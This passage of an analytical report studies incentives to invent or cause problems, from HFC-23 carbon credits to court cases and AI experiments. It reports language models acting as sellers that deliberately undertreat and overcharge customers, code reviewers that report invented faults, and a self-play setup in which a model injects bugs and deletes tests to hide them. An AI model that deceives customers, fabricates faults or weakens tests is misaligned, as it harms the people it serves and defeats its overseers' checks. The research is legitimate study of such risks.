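Many operators did this. Carbon Market Watch studied 163 monitoring reports from the plants. Of the 17 plants that had received credits, 11 ran at or just above their cap on the waste rate, even though the rates at most plants had varied much more before the scheme. One other plant started below its cap and moved above it after its first report. At three plants, the rate moved above and below the cap, and Carbon Market Watch suggested that their operators either had not noticed the incentive or did not want to exploit it.

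It is unlikely that so many plants ended up just above their caps by chance. Two plants give a rough idea of how much waste the plants would have made without the credits. Each had used up its yearly allowance and could earn no credits for an entire monitoring period, and both ran at much lower waste rates in that period than when they could earn them. According to the UNFCCC panel, one of the two, project 1105, averaged 1.1 percent from December 2008 to April 2009, which is about a third less waste per tonne of coolant than its cap allowed. The plant made a normal amount of coolant in those months, so a change in output does not explain the drop.

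*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Each plant serves as its own control, but the comparison covers only two plants. The UNFCCC panel pointed out that the waste rate also depends on catalyst age and other operating conditions. A fresh catalyst could have lowered the rate at one plant just as its credits ran out, but this is unlikely to have happened at both.

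The cap on output had a similar effect. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped making coolant when they reached it. Carbon Market Watch described one that made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The panel thought some of these plants might have made less coolant without the credits, and might have taken business from newer plants with lower waste rates.

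Operators may also have influenced the caps. The UN announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003 but based the caps on data that ran through 2004, so operators who knew about the reward could still raise their caps by increasing output or waste before the measurement ended. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, cite earlier research that found evidence of this.

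Munnings and colleagues do not think the scheme gave away too many credits overall. They studied 12 projects between 2006 and 2013, 11 in China and one in Mexico, and compared the credits with the amount of HFC-23 the plants would have released without the scheme. Some credits did not correspond to any real reduction. But the caps stayed fixed while demand for coolant grew, so plants also burned a lot of gas for which they received no credits. The researchers estimated that this uncredited gas nearly offset the excess credits.

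This estimate depends on a guess about how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme. Their projections for all developing countries from 2002 to 2013 ranged from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23, and a higher projection makes the scheme look better. The estimate also covers the scheme as a whole, which can pay for the right total amount of gas even while some plants make extra gas in order to be paid. The evidence that individual plants responded to the incentive therefore still stands, but the HFC-23 case does not prove that the whole scheme backfired.

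### When Russia dropped the caps

Two chemical works in Russia earned credits without the caps under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for industrialised countries. Both made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment, so between them they had four production plants with waste gas to burn. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that host countries issued 97 percent of the scheme's credits without international oversight.

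*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at these plants. Two of them began with the same caps as the plants in developing countries. In June 2011 they switched to a calculation without the caps, applied retroactively from January 2010. In the second quarter of 2011, waste gas jumped to levels never seen before at these plants, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, so growing demand for the products cannot explain it.

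The third project, which covered SF6 at the plant in Perm, never had caps. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, waste SF6 there was 16.9 percent of useful output from 2008 to 2010, up from 2 percent before the plant could earn credits. The company that runs both plants did not respond to requests for comment.

Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess across the four plants at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for the periods without caps. At the mid-2011 price of more than 10 euros per credit, the excess would be worth around 300 million euros, although the price later fell below 1 euro. The extra gas did little direct harm because the plants burned it. The harm arose when other countries bought the credits and used them to justify their own emissions.

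Inconsistencies in the plants' reports suggest that some of the waste may never have existed. The project in Perm gained approval in 2011 or 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so it reported some of its waste long after the event. The two projects that covered SF6 claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory put yearly SF6 emissions from this source at no more than 53 tonnes from 2000 to 2007. In some periods, two of the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the operators probably did make more gas to earn credits, but the plants' own figures cannot show how much of the extra waste was real and how much was invented.

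Auditors confirmed contradictory claims about two of the projects. The original documents stated that the plants had already burned part of their HFC-23 before the projects began, and one auditing firm confirmed this. The revised documents stated that the plants had burned none before then, and a second firm confirmed that.

Regulators of the larger scheme eventually lowered the cap on the waste rate to 1 percent. Small changes in the cap greatly affect how many credits a plant receives. In an example from the UNFCCC, a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of coolant would receive 23,400 more credits under a cap of 1.2 percent than under a cap of 1 percent. Carbon Market Watch had asked for a cap of 0.2 percent, far below the rate of any plant in the scheme. Every plant would then have reached the cap without trying, so extra waste would have earned nothing, but burning the gas would still have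 been profitable. The same approach could work for other repair payments if the buyer knows roughly how many problems would occur anyway and pays for fewer than that.

The European Union and New Zealand went further and stopped accepting these credits from companies in their own carbon markets. Reported figures for HFC-23 remain unreliable. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, atmospheric measurements imply that the world released 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more of the gas in 2023 than the available reports account for.

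### Convictions for causing the fault

Production records reveal a pattern across many plants but give little evidence of what any one operator intended, while court cases can show an individual's intent but not how common the behavior is.

David Tinley designed programs as a contractor for the engineering company Siemens in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. From about 2014 until May 2016 he planted logic bombs, hidden code that made the programs malfunction after a certain date. *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019) states that Siemens did not know the cause and needed Tinley to fix the failures. He pleaded guilty to intentional damage to a protected computer, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. He was sentenced to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a fine of $7,500, according to *Siemens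 Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019).

This is an almost pure example of the break-and-fix loop. According to SecurityWeek, the programs were spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders. When they failed in May 2016, Tinley was out of town, so he gave the staff his password, and they found the hidden code by accident. It had gone unnoticed for about two years because Tinley wrote the spreadsheets and was the only person who repaired them.

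Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and used them to flood websites with traffic until they failed. Three young men, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in 2017 to crimes connected with it. Jha and White also ran a company that sold protection against such attacks. The guilty pleas are firm evidence that the men built Mirai. It is less certain that they profited from protecting the people they attacked, because the link between the attacks and the company's sales rests more on the journalist Brian Krebs's reporting than on the pleas.

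In a 2015 case involving false diagnoses, a judge sentenced a Detroit-area doctor to 45 years in prison for deliberately giving patients cancer treatments they did not need. Health insurers had paid him at least $17.6 million for them. Neither the patients nor the insurers could easily tell that the treatments were unnecessary, as the credence goods model describes.

These cases show that people do cause and invent problems for money, sometimes for years, but not how common this is. Nobody knows how many contractors had the same opportunity as Tinley and did honest work, or how many did what he did and were never caught.

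### Undercover customers

Researchers can estimate how common such behaviour is by giving experts a problem whose true size the researchers already know. This works well for invented and inflated problems but less well for induced ones, because a researcher would have to notice that the expert had broken something during the visit.

In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), the economist Henry Schneider took a car with faults he had arranged beforehand to a number of garages. On some visits he appeared to be a local who might come back, and on others he appeared to be about to move away. Mechanics often recommended unnecessary repairs and often missed real faults, and their repairs were little better when they thought he might return. A mechanic who overlooks a real fault loses a job he could have charged for, so at least some of these garages were careless or lacked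 skill, and some of the unnecessary repairs were probably honest mistakes too.

In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers with an identical fault to repair shops in Austria and told only some of the shops that an insurer would reimburse the bill. The average bill was about 70 euros without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and from charges for more working time than the repair had taken. Incompetence cannot explain the gap, because an incompetent technician would make the same mistakes whoever paid. When the researchers surveyed repair shops about the higher bills, the shops mainly explained that insured customers care less about the cost.

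The clearest rate of unnecessary recommendations comes from dentistry. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In 28 percent of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with more free appointments did so more often, which would fit some of them looking for work to fill the time. However, the study did not assign free appointments at random, and dentists who have more of them may just be worse dentists. When the patient gave no special information, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often if the patient appeared to have higher social status.

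The 28 percent is the rate of all wrong recommendations, including those that reflect honest disagreement about what a tooth needs. More than two thirds of the dentists recommended no treatment, although they would have earned money from one and were unlikely to be caught. Incentives explain only part of what people do, as in the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues, where some sellers cheated without any financial reason to.

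### From people to AI agents

An AI agent with the same payment rule would face many of the same incentives, but it is unclear whether it would invent or cause problems more or less often than people do. The figure of 28 percent is therefore not a forecast for AI. The Swiss dentists had licences, reputations and consciences to protect, and Tinley risked prison, none of which applies to a coding agent in the same way. But a developer can train an agent to be honest and can inspect everything it does, which nobody can do with a dentist.

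A more definite difference between people and agents is how much effort cheating takes. Rat farmers had to house and feed their animals and carry the tails into town. Where cheating takes little work, a tiny reward can be enough to prompt it. In 2020 Hacktoberfest, a yearly event that promotes free software, offered a T-shirt to the first 75,000 people who submitted four changes to public projects, and the projects received a flood of frivolous changes of a kind an agent can write in seconds.

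Differences between people also limit the damage. Three of the 17 plants with credits showed no sign of aiming for their caps, and most of the dentists recommended no treatment. Copies of one AI model are much more alike. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model that tends to report trivial faults as serious, all of them may well do so.

Shame and prosecution probably mattered less at the chemical plants than in the court cases, because the crediting rules let operators choose their waste rate. This makes the plants a closer parallel to an agent that maximises a score within its instructions. The plants followed the formula closely, running at waste rates just above the cap and stopping production when the credits stopped. In Russia, waste rose in the same quarter that the caps disappeared.

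The method that exposed the plants should also work on agents. An owner could tell a coding agent that closed issues count towards its score in some weeks but not in others, while keeping the code and the rest of the task as similar as possible. If serious faults repeatedly increase in the weeks when closed issues count, the owner has a reason to check the repository's history, although the agent may only be searching harder for real faults.

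## Experiments with AI experts and AI code reviewers

Researchers can give an AI model a problem whose true size they already know, repeat the test hundreds of times and change a single instruction. In some experiments, language models diagnosed and treated problems in a credence goods market, where sellers know more than their customers. These experiments test what a model does when it can profit from a false diagnosis. In others, models reviewed computer programs that were already correct, which tests how often a model reports a fault that isn't there when it gains nothing by doing so.

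### A market run by language models

Erlei and Meub ran their markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They used the usual example numbers, in which the big treatment costs the seller 6, the small one costs 2, and a solved problem is worth 10. In each market, four copies of the model played sellers and four played customers.

Each seller posted its two prices and received a perfectly accurate diagnosis of every customer. It then decided which treatment it would give each customer and which price it would charge. Customers compared prices only after these decisions, and each either chose a seller or stayed away and earned 1.6. The experiment therefore recorded what sellers intended to do even for customers who never came.

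Erlei and Meub used neutral labels in the instructions, "Player A" for a seller and "Player B" for a customer, and told every model to "find a strategy to play this game yourself and plan ahead". They tested four seller objectives under three sets of market rules and ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 600 one-shot markets. The table gives the results for markets in which sellers could supply either treatment and charge either price.

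| Objective in the seller's prompt | Average prices | What sellers intended | Customers who came |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | 5 and 8 | Always the small treatment at the big price | None |
| "Your only objective is to maximize your own payoff in this 1 round" | 5 and 7 | Always the small treatment at the big price | None |
| "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" | 4 and 8 | Mostly honest, with some overtreatment | None |
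| "Your only objective is to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B" | 2 and 6 | Almost always honest | Nearly all |

The customers were right to avoid the default sellers, because paying 8 for a 50 percent chance of a repair worth 10 loses 3 on average. They could see the prices but not the sellers' prompts, so they also avoided the fairness-minded sellers, who would mostly have treated them honestly.

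Liability, the rule that a seller must solve the customer's problem, led every customer to enter the market, whatever the seller's objective. The default and self-interested sellers still billed for the big treatment after supplying the small one, but this made little difference to customers because these sellers charged about 8 for either treatment.

Letting customers see the treatment worked less well. The self-interested sellers posted average prices of 5 and 9, which gave them a margin of 3 on either treatment, so they had nothing to gain from providing the wrong one. They intended to cheat anyway, and no customer came. The default sellers posted 4 and 7, which made the small treatment more profitable. Every customer came and gained 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying away. The customers apparently reacted to the price levels and ignored what the margins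 implied about the sellers' motives.

### Sixteen rounds, and a comparison with students

In a second set of markets, the same eight players met for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and most customers started buying. Erlei and Meub compared these markets with a laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which students played the same game for money. The rates below are for markets without either rule, where customers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

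| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 79% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | 9% |

The students cheated a great deal, but their behavior varied from person to person. Copies of GPT-5.1 with the same prompt behaved almost identically, so their rate of undertreatment was close to either 0 or 100 percent, depending on one sentence in the prompt. When customers could see the treatment, undertreatment fell to 53 percent among the students but stayed at 100 percent among the default AI sellers.

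Letting customers recognise individual sellers did not reliably help either. In markets without rules, self-interested sellers undertreated everyone even when customers could identify them, and the customers kept coming back once prices were low enough. Four such customers earned a combined 55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned 102 by staying out of the market.

The concern for total payoff nearly ended the cheating here, but in markets without rules these sellers charged so little that they lost money on average, which a real business could not keep up. The same objective also permits some false diagnoses. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found in earlier experiments with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that sellers with this objective overcharged 92 percent of the time under liability. An inflated bill moves money from the customer to the seller without changing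 the total, so a seller with this objective has no reason to avoid it.

### How much of this resembles a manufactured problem

Most of the cheating was undertreatment, in which the seller leaves a real problem unsolved. This harms the customer, but it is nearly the opposite of inventing or inflating a problem.

Overcharging is a closer match, but only when the customer's problem is small. Erlei and Meub count it whenever a seller supplies the small treatment and bills for the big one. This exaggerates a small problem, but when the problem is big, the seller has billed for the treatment the customer needed without providing it.

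Overtreatment is the closest equivalent to a coding agent making unnecessary repairs, and the default and self-interested sellers never did it in the 16-round markets. But the design gave these sellers no reason to overtreat, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 avoids unnecessary work. Without rules, a seller earns more by billing for the big treatment than by performing it. When customers could see the treatment, the default sellers who found customers charged about 2.7 and 5.5, so they would have lost money on every big treatment. A fair test would need prices that make overtreatment the most profitable choice.

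Sellers whose prompt mentioned fairness overtreated most, at 25 to 39 percent of small problems. Erlei and Meub connect this with an attempt to equalise the two players' earnings. At prices of 4 and 7, for example, the small treatment leaves the customer with 6 and the seller with 2, while the big treatment leaves them with 3 and 1. The big treatment narrows the gap from 4 to 2 but makes both worse off. An objective that sounds harmless can therefore lead to unnecessary work that a selfish seller would have avoided.

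These results are limited evidence about AI in use, because the prompt told the models to treat the situation as a game and find a strategy, and no person lost money. A model that plays a selfish role in a game might still report honestly to a company that asked it to look after its software. The results do show that GPT-5.1 will give a false diagnosis when it can see the true one, even without explicit instructions to be selfish.

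### People as customers of AI sellers

In Erlei's 2025 experiments with real stakes, people recruited online chose between sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt told the model that its choices affected the earnings of real participants and that it should care only about the seller's payoff. Without rules, the model always chose the small treatment and charged for the big one, just as it had when all the players were AI.

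Erlei also had about 300 people play sellers in the same one-shot game. Between 15 and 20 percent of them chose to overcharge, and about 30 percent intended to cheat at least one customer. In the student experiment, which had the same costs and repair value, the overcharging rate was 79 percent. The students played repeated rounds in a laboratory, while the online sellers played once and had to pass a comprehension test first. Whether AI sellers are more or less honest than people therefore depends on which people they are compared with and which version of the game is played.

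Customers were warier of AI sellers. Without rules, 66 percent approached a human seller and 44 to 50 percent approached an AI one. Liability removed this difference, and 77 or 78 percent approached each type of seller. But under liability, four customers together kept an average of 10.1 with human sellers and 7.6 with the basic AI sellers. The basic AI sellers' own earnings rose from 5.2 to 12.4.

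One version of the AI seller had 300 past choices by human customers in its prompt. When customers could see the treatment, it posted prices of 4 and 8, which have equal margins. About as many customers came to it as to human sellers (66 percent), and it gave all of them the small treatment. The customers' trust was reasonable, because most of the human sellers in Erlei's experiment were honest, but the model reproduced the human sellers' prices without their honesty.

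Disclosing the AI's objective protected customers better. In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. With no rules and the objective hidden, 53 percent of customers chose an AI seller that maximised its own payoff, and 20 percent chose one that maximised the total payoff. When customers could see the objective, those shares changed to 11 and 58 percent. Disclosure worked because the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the one in the prompt. The buyer of a coding agent usually has no such guarantee, and training may have given the agent tendencies that no prompt mentions.

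### Critics that catch more and imagine more

Unlike the market sellers, who received a perfect diagnosis, a code reviewer has to work out for itself whether a program is faulty, so it can report a problem that doesn't exist without trying to deceive anyone.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques of code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs and then rate the critiques. The AI critics caught more of the hidden bugs than experienced human reviewers did, but they also reported more imaginary faults and trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. The team could adjust how many claims the critic made, but did not know which balance between missed bugs and false claims was best. When people edited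 the critic's drafts, the edited critiques contained fewer false claims than the critic's own and were about as thorough.

Those models are long out of date, and their error rates no longer matter. But the trade-off explains why the number of real bugs caught is not enough to judge a reviewer, since a reviewer that rejects every program catches every bug.

### What happens when the reviewer must supply a fix

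Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct programs. They took three public collections of short programming tasks, called HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each of the 737 pairs consisted of a written requirement, a program that was supposed to meet it, and a buggy version. Five models saw one program at a time, without running it, under three prompts:

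- The first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
- Another asked for the same verdict and a short explanation.
- The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

Across the models and collections, the reviewers wrongly rejected an average of 41.9 percent of the correct programs under the first prompt and 60.7 percent under the full one. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 43 of 164 correct programs when it only had to give a verdict and 120 when it also had to supply a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. A developer would have had to look into 77 more false alarms to catch 4 more bugs.

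Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these wrong rejections. Almost half were claims of a logic error, often without an example of an input that would trigger it. Another 14 percent were based on a requirement that the task never stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the false findings were therefore invented problems rather than exaggerations of trivial ones.

### The replication

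All these rates assume that the "correct" programs are correct, but many weren't. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November 2026 and began by checking the programs. The released MBPP file defined its tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Its 533 pairs also came from only 91 tasks, and a single bad program could therefore count against a reviewer several times.

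Some requirements were wrong as well. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and it gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A reviewer that rejected the official solution would have been right, but the benchmark would have counted the rejection as false.

Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and gave the original prompts to six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Before the main run, Farrag decided that only a rise of at least five percentage points would justify switching prompts. After a further close check of the supposedly correct programs that reviewers had rejected, the number of confirmed defective programs that had passed the first check came to 79.

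| Reviewers and scoring | Wrongly rejected, verdict only | Wrongly rejected, with explanation and fix | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's six models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| The same six, after the first check | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| The same six, after the further check | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made the newer models reject more correct code. The estimated rate of these rejections rose for all six models, with 158 verdicts changing from acceptance to rejection and 22 changing the other way. But the increase was much smaller than in the original study. After the first check, its 95 percent interval was 4.0 to 6.7 points, so it was unclear whether the effect reached the five-point threshold. After the further check, the interval was 1.1 to 3.2 points, well below the threshold.

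The further check favours the reviewers somewhat, because Farrag mostly searched for defects in programs that they had rejected. Faulty programs that every reviewer accepted probably still count as correct, which lowers the false rejection rate. Another 29 programs failed only at numeric limits, such as when a whole number became too large for Java to store. If these count as correct, the rates are 5.0 and 8.7 percent. A report of such a fault is true, but the problem could still be inflated if the program will never handle numbers that large.

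Asking only for an explanation raised the rejection rate after the first check from 10.6 to 14.0 percent, and also asking for a fix added about 2 more points. Better models seem less affected. Under the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 3.8 percent of programs, an increase of 1.9 points, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected 18.6 percent, an increase of 7.8 points. Those figures use the labels from the first check, so some of the rejections were probably right.

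The reviewers rejected about 99 percent of the buggy programs with either prompt, but only the full prompt also produced explanations and fixes that a developer could use. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, the reviewer's fix passed the task's tests 93 percent of the time. Other AI models that Farrag used as judges found that the explanation identified the actual bug in 99.5 percent of these reviews. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the full prompt adds 2 false rejections and provides about 9 working fixes.

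The fewer programs are faulty, the less a developer can trust a rejection. At Farrag's final error rates, about 12 percent of rejections are wrong if 30 programs in 100 are buggy, about 35 percent if 10 are, and about 85 percent if only one is. A reviewer that works well on rough drafts can therefore produce mostly false alarms on mature software, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Repairs to code that worked

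A fix for an invented problem can create a real one. After the first check, Farrag had 406 proposed fixes for programs that still counted as correct. Of these, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run. After excluding programs that later proved defective, 121 fixes remained, and 35 of them (29 percent) failed or did not run. An owner who applied such a fix without testing it would turn a false report into an induced problem, and the same agent might later earn a reward for repairing it.

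Running code does not help a reviewer judge a program if it runs only its own fixed version. That can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. Farrag also tried OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, with the GPT-6.2 Astra model and permission to run Python. It accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 (18 percent) that had passed the first check. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

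Jin and Chen had proposed a filter that runs both the original program and the proposed fix. It overturns a rejection if the original passes its tests and the two behave alike, or if the fix fails where the original works. In their study, this cut wrong rejections on HumanEval from an average of 55 percent to 16 percent. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned only 62 of 195 "false" rejections. It often let a rejection stand because the two programs gave different answers. Where they differed on an input that the task allowed, the requirement usually supported the fix, so many of the remaining "false" rejections were sound.

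### Reviewers told not to repair anything

Models reject correct code even when the prompt forbids them from fixing code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each of the 114 designs has a correct version and a buggy one, and simulation confirmed which was which. The prompt told the reviewer to judge only the code it received and included the instruction "do not write or repair RTL" (the type of code under review).

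Each model wrongly rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs. Together they made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, so the quality of a reviewer depended almost entirely on how often it rejected correct code. Sometimes the models rejected correct code because they misapplied the rules of Verilog. Other times they invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, much as Jin and Chen's reviewers had done with Python.

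The worst reviewers were mostly older models, but newer or larger models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2 percent of correct designs, the larger but older Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11 percent, and GPT-5.4 rejected 29 percent. No version of the test included a request for a repair, so these figures cannot show whether the ban on repairs reduced false rejections.

A reviewer can also reach a correct verdict but report a false finding. Mahmud checked the explanations for the buggy designs that reviewers had rejected and found that 94 percent identified the real defect. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they blamed a piece of legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. An owner who counted this as a success would have rewarded the models for reporting an invented problem.

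Asking for the reason before the verdict helped more than telling the models to trace the design step by step. Mahmud's standard form asked for the verdict first. For the three models that gained most from a revised prompt, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the design step by step while still giving the verdict first lowered it by 1 point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasoning written after the verdict cannot change it. The full prompt in the Python studies also puts the verdict first, which may have contributed to the false rejections there. Models that already reason at length before they answer gained little from the new order.

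Asking the same model again is a weaker remedy. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority answer. All five answers agreed in 93 to 94 percent of cases, so voting did not improve accuracy. Farrag found somewhat more variation. When the same reviewer judged the program a second time, 28 of 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs became acceptances.

### False findings without a reward

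During the test, none of these code reviewers was rewarded for finding faults. In the Python studies, the full prompt made rejecting a program more work than accepting it, because only a "no" required an explanation and a fix. The reviewers still rejected correct programs more often under that prompt, so error explains these rejections better than gaming does.

Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict on a program conflicted with its explanation. In 93 percent of them, it rejected the program but described the code as correct in its explanation. This also suggests that GPT-4o was not trying to pass off false faults as real, since an agent doing so would have little reason to contradict its own finding.

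The prompt may have encouraged some of these errors. Farrag notes that AI assistants tend to accept the premise of a request, and a request for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. Earlier training may also have rewarded models for finding faults. These experiments cannot rule that out, because they varied the request but not the training.

The market experiments have the opposite limitation. Their sellers had an incentive to misdiagnose and always knew the correct diagnosis, so a false diagnosis could not be an honest mistake. A bug-finding agent rewarded for each report has a similar incentive but can also make honest mistakes. None of these studies gave reviewers the same correct programs with and without a payment for each reported fault, which would show how many false reports the payment adds.

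Even without gaming, a reward for each report would favour the reviewers that make the most mistakes. Each model judged 228 pieces of code, a correct and a buggy version of each of Mahmud's 114 designs. GPT-4.1 reported 179 of them as faulty and Claude Haiku 5.5 reported 112, but they caught almost the same number of real bugs, 112 and 110 respectively. A company that kept whichever model reported more faults would choose GPT-4.1, which raised 67 false alarms.

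## Training one model to create bugs and to repair them

Some AI developers now reward a model for creating bugs, unlike the code reviewers in those experiments, who were neither asked to create faults nor rewarded for finding them. Examples for practising repairs are scarce because each needs a broken program and tests that check whether it works again, so developers have a model break the programs itself. This is a form of *self-play*, in which a model learns from tasks set by itself or a copy of itself. As the *injector*, the model puts a bug into working code, and as the *solver*, it tries to repair the bug. The injector deceives nobody, because the developers asked for these bugs, but it is an agent rewarded for creating problems, and researchers can study which problems it learns to create.

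### A bug in five files

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe a detailed example called Self-play SWE-RL in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One language model plays both roles and receives a different prompt for each. As injector, it starts with a working copy of a real code repository and no information about known bugs or about how to run the tests. It has to work out the testing for itself. It then submits five files that together define one bug:

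- a patch that breaks the code
- a patch that deletes or loosens tests that would reveal the damage
- a script that runs the relevant tests
- a list of test files that the system restores to their original form before it marks a repair
- a small program, called a parser, that turns the raw test output into a list of passes and failures

In the online shop, an injector could break the free-delivery rule and delete a test for an order of exactly 50 euros. The remaining tests would still pass.

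The deleted test then becomes the solver's assignment. The system reverses the deletion and shows it to the solver as tests to be added, which the current code fails. The solver gets no written description of the bug. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write ordinary issue reports, but the reports tended to copy the tests, contradict themselves or resemble one another.

Before the solver starts, the system deletes the repository's history and saves the broken code as the first commit, so that the solver can't copy the correct line from an older version. If the solver fails, its attempt leaves the code broken in a new way, and the system uses the result as another bug. It does this only once per bug, because further rounds would probably produce repeats.

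### Checking that the bug is real

The system runs the submission before it accepts the bug. The listed test files must exist in the original repository and include every file that the injector weakened. On the original code, the script must produce a minimum number of passing tests, and the parser must read the results reliably. The bug must change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of those tests. Weakening the tests must then hide some of the failures.

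An injector could meet the minimum number of changed files by breaking one file and making harmless edits to others. A check called inverse mutation testing catches this. Suppose a bug changes the shop's files for delivery, discounts and page layout. The system starts with all three changes in place, restores only the delivery file and runs the original tests. If at least one failing test now passes, the delivery file was part of the bug. The system repeats this for the discount and layout files, each time leaving the other two broken. If restoring the layout file makes no failing test pass, the system rejects the whole submission.

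The check can also reject real bugs. If two files each break the same tests on their own, restoring only one of them fixes none of those tests, so the bug is rejected. And because the check works file by file, it can miss pointless edits inside a file that does contribute to the bug.

These rules give good evidence that the fault exists and that the injector's patch caused it. None of them tests whether a programmer would ever make such a mistake, and this omission matters.

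### A reward for bugs that are hard but not impossible

The solver makes several attempts at each valid bug. The fraction that succeed is the *solve rate*, s, which determines the injector's reward. The constant α, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.8, controls the penalty for bugs that are too easy or too hard.

| Result | Injector's reward | With α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The bug fails the checks | −1 | −1 |
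| Every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds | −α | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − (1 + α)s | 1 − 1.8s |

The solver's reward is simpler. An attempt earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

Suppose two of eight attempts repair a bug. The solve rate is 0.25, so the injector's reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. If only one attempt succeeded, the reward would be 0.775, the highest possible with eight attempts, and if none did, it would be −0.8. Whether a single attempt succeeds by chance can therefore decide whether the injector gets the highest reward or nearly the lowest.

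This makes very hard bugs a bad bet. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the injector's average reward over many such bugs is

1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)⁸],

where (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight attempts fail.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Injector's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
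| 80% | almost 0% | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues put the best target solve rate at around 0.2, and the formula gives 0.26 for eight attempts. The injector therefore does best with bugs that the solver repairs about once in four or five tries. This target depends on the number of attempts but not on α. With 64 attempts, it would be about 0.06, because that many attempts would make it possible to distinguish rare success from none.

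The agent in the online shop earned its point when a repair succeeded, whereas the injector here usually earns more when repairs fail. If s is between 0 and 1, the solver earns 2s − 1 on average, and adding the injector's reward gives only (1 − α)s, or 0.2s. An agent that received both rewards would gain very little by breaking code and fixing it again. The training doesn't add the two rewards, since each role learns only from its own, but the calculation shows how penalizing easy bugs can remove most of the incentive to break code and then fix it.

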